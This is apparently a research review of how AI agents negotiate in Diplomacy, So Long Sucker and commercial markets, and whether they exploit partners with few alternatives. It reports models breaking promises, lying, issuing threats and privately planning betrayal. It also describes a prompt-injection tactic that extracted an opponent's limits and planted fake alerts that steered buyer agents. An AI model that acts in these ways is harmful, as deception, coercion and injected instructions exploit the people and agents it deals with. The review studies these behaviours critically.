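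To look for cultivated dependence, researchers could compare how often Cicero urged other players to attack someone it had just promised to help, as it did with England, with how often it urged attacks on players to whom it had promised nothing. They would also need to check what Cicero did next. If it then made demands of the isolated player, that would suggest it had gained leverage, but if it only took the player's territory, the isolation was part of an ordinary attack.

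## General-purpose language models playing Diplomacy

A general-purpose language model can now play the full game of Diplomacy with only a prompt, whereas Cicero learned to write its messages from millions of human ones. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text, lists possible orders, and prompts the model first for messages and then for orders. They had a range of models play France, each in 20 games. A small model, Devstral-Small, played the other six powers, so every model faced the same weak opposition. Players exchanged messages in three rounds before each turn, and the games stopped in the game year 1925. The researchers kept the prompt short to avoid steering the models, though it included the advice to "expand aggressively".

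### What counts as a broken promise

To measure how reliable the models were, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge in eight games for each of four models. One copy picked out the promises in France's messages, including conditional ones ("If you...") and implicit ones ("Let's..." or "We should..."). A second copy compared each promise with France's orders that turn. France could break a promise by attacking, helping someone else attack, or failing to do what it had said it would.

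Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. The paper's figures by type of promise imply rates of about 44% for Qwen3 and 46% for Mistral-Small.

| Share of promises broken | Defence (such as non-aggression) | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
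| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues call these betrayal rates and suggest that models make promises they can easily keep and break the ones that would most limit their freedom. But a France that ordered every unit to hold its position would produce much the same pattern, because it would keep all its promises not to attack and break all its promises to give support or join an attack. Some of the models did hold a lot. Support made up 35% of Mistral-Small's promises, more than any other type, but 58.9% of its orders were holds before the researchers improved its prompt.

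Supporting another country's unit was also difficult because the prompt's list of possible orders left out this kind of support. A model had to work out those orders itself and could write an invalid one even when it planned to help the other country. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and if a retry failed, the software substituted a hold.

The judging may have inflated the rates further. "Let's attack Munich together" could count as a promise even if the other player said no. The second judge's instructions cover only the sender's actions, so the judge could mark a conditional promise as broken when the recipient hadn't met the condition. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. All three were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so the check wouldn't reveal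 mistakes they shared.

Breaking a promise of defence or neutrality is better evidence of betrayal, because France usually has to move against someone to do it. Kimi K2 and Gemini also differ most on these promises. Kimi K2 promised joint attacks about twice as often as Gemini did, but this explains little of the gap in how often they broke promises. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi K2 would still have broken about 48% of its own. Kimi K2 therefore probably betrayed its partners more often, although chance could have a large effect on results from only eight games per model.

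Researchers could check the models' intentions more directly by reading their notes. After the talks, the software asked each model to write down which moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to make them. A broken promise was a betrayal if the model had written that it would break it, and a mistake if the model had written that it would keep it but then gave an invalid order. The judge's instructions included the promises and the orders but not these notes.

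The wording of the prompt may matter too. A more aggressive prompt raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10. Every, the media company that ran the AI Diplomacy project, reports that similar prompting turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". Neither source reports how such prompts affected promise-breaking.

### Kimi K2's threats and concessions

The evidence closest to exploitation comes from two games that Duffy and colleagues describe in detail. In the first, Kimi K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In autumn 1906, Kimi K2 demanded that Italy pull back its armies in Tyrolia and Venice. If Italy complied, France would move an army into Tuscany, next to Rome, and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. If Italy refused, it would face "war with a French boot on your throat". Italy complied fully. France attacked anyway in spring 1908,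 and Kimi K2 wrote in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy.

This looks like a real betrayal, but the promise-tracking method could easily have missed it because the judge compared each promise only with that turn's orders, and France attacked three turns after the ultimatum.

Kimi K2 may also have been trying to make Italy dependent on it, because each concession left Italy less able to defend itself if it refused the next demand. But Kimi K2 then attacked instead of demanding more, so it may have just wanted the territory. In the diary entry that Duffy and colleagues quote, Kimi K2 discusses the position of the armies but not whether anyone would help Italy.

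In the second game, Kimi K2 played Turkey and OpenAI's o3 played Russia. In autumn 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi K2 accepted, although Duffy and colleagues consider this a poor deal because Turkey could still have defended itself. Russia took Constantinople and moved on Ankara, and by autumn 1905 it had taken Turkey's last supply centre. Kimi K2 agreed to disband its remaining fleet and offered Russia intelligence about Italy.

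Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi K2 bullies weak models and submits to strong ones. Two games can't establish this, because the opponents weren't the only difference between them. In the second game, Kimi K2 also played a different country and was in a much worse position. The prompts printed in the paper identify the other players only by country, so Kimi K2 would have had to infer their strength from how they played. A better test would put Kimi K2 in the same position twice, once with Devstral-Small as its neighbour and once with o3.

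o3's conduct may be the better example of exploiting a partner with few alternatives. It obtained a very one-sided deal from Turkey, which may have had no other potential ally. In its last messages, Turkey complained that Italy had betrayed their partnership and that Russia had formed an alliance of eastern powers. But Turkey wrote these messages two years after o3 demanded Constantinople, and the paper doesn't report whether Turkey had an ally when o3 made the demand.

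Threats like these may have helped Kimi K2 against Devstral-Small. When o3 and Kimi K2 each played France without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points higher on a measure based on survival, supply centres and early wins. With messages, it led by only 0.65 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the lead shrank because o3 had formed good relationships and was reluctant to take territory from its allies. Kimi K2 may also have gained more from talking, since it was good at getting concessions from a weak opponent.

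### Weak partners and partners without allies

Duffy and colleagues also found that models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours. This may be largely because they had more opportunity to break them. France can hardly attack Turkey in the first few years, so it will keep a promise not to attack whether or not the promise was sincere.

Even if weakness made neighbours easier to betray, that wouldn't show that the models exploited a lack of alternatives. Suppose Italy has only three supply centres, but Austria will support it whatever France does. Italy is weak, but it can refuse a bad offer from France and work with Austria instead. Now suppose Italy has seven supply centres and is at war with Austria, Germany and Turkey. It is much stronger, but it depends heavily on France. A model that targets weak countries would treat Italy worse in the first case, while a model that exploits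 limited alternatives would demand more from it in the second.

The software already records much of what researchers would need to separate the two. Supply centres measure Italy's strength. After each round of talks, every model rates its relationship with every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally, so Austria's and Germany's ratings of Italy roughly indicate whether Italy has other friends. Orders to support Italian units would be stronger evidence. Researchers could then check whether France broke more promises to partners without other friends, using the same controls that a study of Cicero's transcripts would need.

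They would also need to account for France's size. As their own territory grew, nearly all the models rated other powers as more hostile, even when those powers remained fairly neutral towards them. A large France might therefore betray all its partners more often, not just those that have lost their allies.

The test suggested for Cicero, replaying one position with and without an ally for Italy, would avoid most of these problems. Duffy and colleagues' software could run this test, because it can restart a game at a chosen turn and repeat it up to 120 times for less than $10.

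### Finding an ally through lies and apologies

Duffy and colleagues used replays to test whether a country with no allies could win other powers over. The replays started from a position in 1920 in which all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy. Three models took turns playing Turkey, and the researchers told them to improve its relationships by a particular method, such as reasoned argument, a sincere apology, lying, or an appeal to empathy or fairness. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. Each model tried each method 20 times, and an attempt succeeded if another power afterwards rated Turkey as better than an enemy.

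Lies succeeded 11% of the time. Lies and apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had almost no effect. In the version published in 2026, Duffy and colleagues add that the results for these weaker methods were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini had very little success with any of these methods.

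A player without allies may therefore be able to escape isolation by lying, at least with Mistral-Small. But the experiment measured only how ratings changed during one round of talks. It didn't test whether powers that stopped rating Turkey as an enemy would then support its units, or even stop attacking it. The other powers also had no weakness for Turkey to exploit, so the result is better evidence about deception than about bargaining power.

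### How people and models negotiate

Four months after Duffy and colleagues' first version, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared the language that people and models use. They sorted messages into eight tactics based on Aristotle's division of rhetoric into credibility, logic and emotion:

- *Credibility:* discussing moves, and sharing information about other players.
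- *Logic:* giving reasons for past or future moves.
- *Emotion:* building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts.

A language model labelled which of eight tactics appeared in the messages of 4,000 games between people on webDiplomacy. Each tactic correlated weakly with gaining supply centres in the same year, from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves, with rapport at 0.20 and reasoning at 0.18. Players who write more tend to use more of every tactic, so Li and colleagues also adjusted for message length. After this adjustment, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains, while reasoning, reassurance and sharing information were associated with smaller ones. These results don't show that the tactics caused the gains, since players who are doing well may have more moves to discuss.

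The researchers then gave three small models 1,000 situations from these games and asked each to answer another player's last message. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics, and a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it. All three used reassurance and personal thoughts less than people did, but they used words that signal affiliation, commitment or politeness between 1.4 and 2 times as often. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining territory brought the models' tactics slightly closer to the human mix. The models never played a game, so we don't know whether this would have helped them win.

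This classification can't identify exploitation, because it has no category for threats, demands or references to a partner's alternatives. Kimi K2's ultimatum to Italy would probably count as discussing moves and giving reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a player controlling Turkey, who had previously betrayed Russia, told Russia that Turkey was "the only power who has incentive to offer you a fair alliance" and that everyone else would just use it. Russia then made the attacks that Turkey had proposed. Li and colleagues list the message's features as proposed moves, reasons, rapport and information about other players. But Turkey was also arguing that Russia had no other fair ally, whether or not that was true. Counting such messages would be a simple way to find out whether models make the same argument.

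### Other games that require allies

Newer models have also played Diplomacy, but published results seldom cover how they treated their partners. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, for example, lists a performance score of 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and 57% for Claude Opus 4.5 but does not report broken promises. Two 2026 studies of other games are more informative.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler conquest game for four players. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two of the map's four regions, sees only nearby territory, and can make private, non-binding deals. Players can also send troops to support an opponent. Forty people played a total of 82 games, each against three models, and the researchers replayed the same starting positions with models in all four seats.

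The models kept their agreements more often than Duffy and colleagues' figures might suggest. A mix of six models kept 70.2% of their agreements and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, compared with 65.4% for people. Only deals that both sides had accepted counted as agreements, which is a stricter standard than counting every use of "Let's". Judging by its private reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro also sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mix of models. A model can therefore keep more of its agreements while deceiving its partners more often, for example by hiding that it needs the same territory.

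People were tougher negotiators, promising to send an opponent troops in about one of every 16 deals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about one of every two. People won 41.5% of their games, about the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro and nearly twice that of the mix of models.

O'Neill and colleagues also came close to testing what happens to a player with few possible allies. When they barred one model from negotiating, its win rate dropped from 22.2% to 12.3%. When they told it to deal with only one opponent, it won 16.7% of games, though this smaller drop could be due to chance. Allies are clearly valuable in this game, but the win rates don't show whether other players exploited the restricted model. The single-partner version is more promising for studying this, because a model that can't negotiate can't accept a bad deal, whereas researchers could check whether a sole partner asked for more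 troops or broke more agreements. However, the instruction reduced the average number of opponents the model approached only from 1.51 to 1.20, and the partner may not have known about it.

The other study used So Long Sucker, a game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. Four players place coloured chips on piles and try to capture them. A player who runs out of chips must get some from another player or drop out, and the last one left wins. According to *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a self-published project from early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank". It promised to return them later, then declared the bank closed.

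This fairly clearly cultivates dependence, since a player who hands over chips may soon need Gemini's help to stay in the game. The project reports 23 mentions of the bank in 146 games against other models and none in 16 games among four copies of Gemini. It concludes that Gemini exploits weaker models and cooperates with its equals. But at the same rate, 16 games would produce only two or three mentions, so finding none could easily be chance. The copies did cooperate more openly. They mentioned taking turns, or "rotation", 377 times, compared with 12 in the other games, although copies of one model may also just repeat each other's phrases.

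Gemini won 70% of the longest games against other models according to the project's later account, but 90% according to an earlier version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. It won only 3.7% of games against people. In 605 games with one person and three models, people won 88.4% of the time, partly because the models mostly attacked one another. The alliance bank came up seven times in these games.

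In one of the project's examples, Gemini privately reasoned, "Yellow is weak. I should ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow, then betray Blue," and then proposed an alliance to the player with the yellow chips. Gemini was clearly lying to a weak player, but the reason it gave was Yellow's weakness, and the quoted reasoning doesn't address whether Yellow could have found another ally.

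## Negotiations outside games and what may carry over

In Diplomacy and similar games, players try to beat one another. People who negotiate over a house, a job or a supply contract usually want the deal itself, and many will deal with the same partner again. Researchers and companies have had AI agents negotiate in settings closer to these, some with real goods and money. None of the published results seems to measure whether an agent took more from partners with worse alternatives, but they help show whether the conditions that reward exploitation in games also exist elsewhere.

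### Business students against GPT-5

In one of PieArena's business-school exercises, students finishing a negotiation course sold a small property to OpenAI's GPT-5. Each side knew only its own alternative, and the two reservation prices were $200,000 apart. In the 68 completed sales that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the students kept 39.7% of this surplus and GPT-5 kept the rest. Students did better in a job negotiation with seven issues, for which they had just had extra coaching. They kept 53.8% of the surplus, though this small lead could be due to chance.

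GPT-5 got its good price without driving many people away. Of all 89 property negotiations, 82 ended in a deal, a much higher rate than Facebook's most stubborn agent achieved with people in 2017. However, the students had a reason to accept a poor price, because a $200 lottery rewarded completed deals and none of the incentives that Zhu and colleagues list paid more for a better price.

Every seller had the same alternative and GPT-5 couldn't see it, so GPT-5's lead isn't evidence that it exploited limited alternatives. A simple extension would give half the students a rival buyer and tell GPT-5 which ones.

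Zhu and colleagues also had 13 language models negotiate with each other, and used another model to count their lies. That model saw both sides' private instructions, so it could catch a negotiator that misstated its own alternative or made up a rule. Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 told 34, and Grok 4 told 11. Several models lied much more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 23 lies per 100 messages to 50. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price leaves more room for claims that nobody can check, such as quotes from other suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied about half as often when price was the only issue.

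In the negotiations with several issues, the side that lied more tended to get slightly more of the surplus, with an extra 1.9 percentage points for a typical difference in lying between the two sides. This is a correlation, and the lie counts are rough, since eight judge models agreed only weakly on them (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement).

A second judge rated how suitable each negotiator would be for repeat business. Better-rated negotiators took a slightly smaller share. The ratings had little to do with honesty: Gemini 3 Pro lied the most and had the third-best rating, while Grok 3 Mini lied the least and had the worst. The second judge saw only the conversation, not the private instructions, so it could not detect a well-told lie. A real customer is in the same position and might go back to a negotiator that had deceived them.

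### Warm and dominant agents

A much larger competition suggests that pushing for good terms has a drawback even in a single negotiation. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for a negotiating agent. Every prompt ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and faced every other prompt in three negotiations, over a chair purchase, a home rental and a job offer, which produced about 120,000 conversations. Another model scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest).

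Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals, and in the rental and job negotiations they earned more points overall. But they earned fewer points per deal, while dominant agents earned more per deal. Selection could explain part of this. If warm agents also close difficult negotiations that others abandon, their average deal will look worse even if they bargain just as well.

The prompt that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, which means planting text that another model wrongly treats as an instruction. The injected text got the other agent to reveal what it was willing to offer. Whenever that agent then proposed something worse, the agent using the prompt asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The prompt's author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

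This agent found out the most its partner could concede, which is the information an exploiter needs. But it did so with every partner, so its success doesn't show that it treated weak partners differently. Its partners also rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition. These ratings lowered its overall ranking, but no partner could refuse to deal with it again, because each pair met only once per exercise.

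### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. It ran for one week in December 2025, and each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted and what prices they would accept. The agents then haggled in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

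Anthropic ran three more versions of the market with the same people and belongings, and didn't say which version was real until the end. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

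People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05.

The published results don't include how many alternatives each trader had, but alternatives clearly affected some prices. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several agents bid for it. In another run, Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35. We can't tell how much of the $30 gap came from the better model and how much from the competing buyers.

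The four runs would allow a good test of this because the people and the goods stayed the same, but the number of bidders for an item could vary by chance. Anthropic could check whether the same buyer's agent made a lower opening offer for an item when nobody else had bid on it.

Telling an agent to be aggressive made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for that, the gain was about $1, which could be due to chance, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that it didn't set up the market to be especially competitive. Sellers could usually keep their items, and the traders were colleagues, one of whom asked for a friendly agent to avoid seeming like "a haggler".

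### Buyers that stop looking

An agent can have many alternatives and still bargain as if it had none. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI agents acting for up to 100 customers bought meals or hired contractors from up to 300 businesses. Each buying agent had instructions to find the lowest-priced business that met all its customer's requirements. It could search, message businesses, wait for proposals and pay.

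The agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. In many cases they almost never accepted the third. This may have been harmless in the test itself. A companion test of search rankings used three identical businesses, and if this one did too, the buyer would have gained nothing by waiting.

Other results suggest that the agents do pass up better deals. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, most models still contacted only a few of them. Customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 (which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning), and by only 4% with GPT-4o.

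A seller who knew this could charge such a buyer almost as much as one with no other seller to turn to. The simulation can't show whether selling agents would learn to do so, because neither side learned from earlier sales. But it suggests that the number of sellers in a market may overstate how well a buyer's agent can protect itself.

Bansal and colleagues also tested sales tactics that steer buyers away from their alternatives. One restaurant's description warned of contamination at nearby restaurants. Another posed as an emergency alert, falsely reported that a named rival had closed because of an *E. coli* outbreak, and told agents not to contact other restaurants. These messages make a buyer more dependent on the seller by convincing it that its other options are gone.

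The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and planted instructions often led them to give all their business to the manipulative seller. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, so the results are evidence of how easily buyers' agents fall for such tactics, but not of whether sellers' agents would choose them.

### Chatbots that bargain with suppliers

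Companies already use AI to negotiate with suppliers, whose income depends on the results. The best-known case is Walmart, which uses a chatbot from the software company Pactum. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. About 20% had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring people to negotiate would have cost Walmart more than it gained.

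In a pilot, the chatbot reached an agreement with 64% of the 100 small suppliers that Walmart invited. ProcureCon quotes these results and adds that Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending involved. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* gives later figures of 68% for agreements and 3% for savings. A Pactum co-founder told Fortune (2021) that customers like Walmart gained between 2.8% and 6.8% in profitability per deal.

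Suppliers seem to like the system. About 75% preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. But a supplier that found the process convenient could still have got worse terms than a person would have given it. Most of these figures come from Walmart or Pactum, which both have an interest in the system looking good.

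None of the accounts of the Walmart pilot gives the share of each supplier's sales that went to Walmart, so it is unclear whether small suppliers depended on Walmart much more than Walmart depended on them. The pilot covered goods and services that Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services. A cart manufacturer might sell much of its output to Walmart, while a local repair firm might have plenty of other customers. Chain Store Age reported that Walmart planned to use Pactum with vendors of low-volume, niche products, and some of those may be hard for Walmart to replace.

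The suppliers' alternative in these talks may also have been better than it looks. Many already had contracts, so a supplier that turned down the chatbot presumably kept its old terms for a while, which is much safer than losing Walmart as a customer.

Dependence matters more when a contract runs out. Suppose two suppliers each sell Walmart goods for $100,000 that cost $90,000 to make. The first has another customer who would pay $95,000, and the second has none. Both would accept a 3% price cut, but only the second would accept 8%. A chatbot that asks both for 3% isn't exploiting the second supplier's lack of alternatives, while one that asks only the second for 8% probably is. Average savings aren't enough to tell these behaviors apart, because a 3% average could mean 3% from every supplier, or 12% from a quarter of them and nothing from the rest.

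Pactum's own marketing also leaves out suppliers that refused. *Capture savings* advertises a median of 30 extra days for buyers to pay, but only "where suppliers improved their terms". A supplier that waits an extra 30 days for its money is in effect lending to the buyer, which costs most for a small firm that can't borrow cheaply.

Some systems may learn about individual suppliers. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the logistics research centre MIT CTL, reports that an AI used by the shipping company Maersk got better prices after more rounds with a particular supplier. The AI may have learned how badly the supplier needed Maersk, or just what the supplier's costs were and which trades it preferred. A person at Maersk approves the final agreement, whereas Walmart lets its system close deals for some frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval.

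A company could find out whether its chatbot exploits dependence by comparing the chatbot's first requests to suppliers that sell most of their output to the company with its first requests to similar suppliers that don't. *AI and Procurement* examines how suppliers' price quotes respond when a buyer uses a chatbot and signals that a smart algorithm will choose the supplier. Researchers could use the same approach to vary what the chatbot knows about a supplier's other customers.

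### When exploitation would carry over

The argument that agents will exploit partners outside games assumes that the agent pursues its own side's gain, that it can tell that the partner is dependent, that the partner accepts poor terms instead of walking away, and that later partners don't punish the agent for it. The design of the hold-up experiment with frontier models came close to meeting all four conditions, and its buyers offered almost nothing. The settings in this section meet them less fully.

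| Setting | Pursues own gain | Can tell who is dependent | Partner accepts poor terms | No later punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property sale (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes | Only if the student reveals it | Often: 92% of talks ended in a deal | Yes, one meeting |
| Prompt competition (Vaccaro and colleagues) | Depends on the prompt | Only if the partner reveals it | Less often from cold agents | Yes, except in ratings |
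| Office market (Anthropic) | Mostly | Partly, from other bids | Sellers could keep their goods | Uncertain: colleagues, but few noticed |
| Simulated market (Bansal and colleagues) | Yes | Not tested | Buyers often take the first offer | Yes, no memory |
| Walmart's chatbot | Yes, within limits | Possibly, from company records | About a third declined | Unknown |

The first premise is the easiest to meet, because a company usually deploys a negotiating agent to get better terms for itself. Pactum's analysts start by working out what the customer values in a deal, and the customer sets limits on what the chatbot may concede. Those limits keep the customer from giving away too much, but stopping the chatbot from asking too much of a supplier would take a separate rule, such as a cap on the price cut it may request.

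The second premise often fails between strangers. A student can keep quiet about having no other buyer. The premise is more likely to hold for a large company, which knows how much it buys from each supplier and can often estimate the supplier's total sales. The agent would still need to see those figures and draw the right conclusion from them. The smaller models in the hold-up study often failed at that last step, but the stronger ones didn't.

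Overall refusal rates overstate how well partners with few alternatives can protect themselves by refusing. About a third of the suppliers in Walmart's pilot didn't reach an agreement, but those were probably the ones best able to do without one. A supplier with no other customers may have to accept terms that most suppliers would reject. People sometimes turn down an unfair offer even though they lose by it, as they did with the 2017 Facebook agents, but that is easier when the loss is a few points in a game than when it is a firm's main source of income.

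The fourth premise may hold more widely than it seems, because partners can punish only what they notice. The honest agents in DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments could see when a partner had broken a contract, and could retaliate. But a low price doesn't break a promise, and a supplier may never learn that a competitor with more customers got a better price. In the office market, people with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair. A supplier that does notice still can't credibly threaten to leave if it has no other buyer, though it can warn others.

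Given these premises, exploitation is most likely to carry over where a large buyer negotiates with many small suppliers. The buyer has the data, each supplier sees only its own contract, and some suppliers can't leave. The case is weaker for one-off sales between people, where the agent rarely knows who is desperate and most sellers can keep what they own.

### How games can mislead

Games can overstate how much agents would exploit people. Many involve a single meeting and a fixed sum to divide, so the agent has nothing to lose by taking everything it can. In the job negotiation, where both sides could gain from trades, GPT-5 no longer did better than the students. A real buyer may also need its suppliers to stay in business. If a retailer demands terms so harsh that its only supplier of a niche product closes, it can no longer get that product.

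Prompts written for conflict add to the problem. The vending-machine agents that tried to make rivals dependent were competing under threat of shutdown. The employees' agents faced no such threat, and even those told to bargain hard gained little from it.

But games can also understate the risk, because most of them fix each side's alternatives in advance, so an agent can't make its partner more dependent. In business, a buyer can ask for exclusivity, request custom equipment, or gradually take up more of a supplier's output. Each step may benefit the supplier at the time. A supplier that gives up its other customers for one large, steady order may do well for years, but it may have few alternatives when the contract comes up for renewal.

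An illustration on Pactum's website shows how ordinary such a step can look. An agent offers a supplier three options for longer payment terms. The supplier agrees to wait 75 days for its money instead of 30, in return for an invitation to bid on all the buyer's future contracts. This may be a fair trade, and nothing in it suggests an attempt to gain leverage. But if the supplier wins many of those contracts, it will do more of its business with that buyer and have less cash to survive on if it loses that buyer. Researchers who studied only this negotiation would miss the effect, because it would appear in later ones.

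Games probably overstate how often an agent would exploit a partner in a single deal, and they probably provide too little evidence about whether it would try to make a partner dependent on it over many deals.

The experiments in this section can't show whether a model trained to bargain for profit would also treat people differently in other work. The students and the agents in the two markets dealt with general-purpose models, and the competition varied only the prompts, so none of the experiments compared a model before and after bargaining training.

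Researchers could make that comparison with the trained buyers and sellers from the 2026 experiments. For example, they could use each trained model and its untrained original as customer service agents, and have customers ask for a refund they are owed. Some customers would mention that they could easily switch to another company, and others that they couldn't. If the trained model offered less to the customers who couldn't switch, and the original didn't, the habit would have carried over beyond bargaining.
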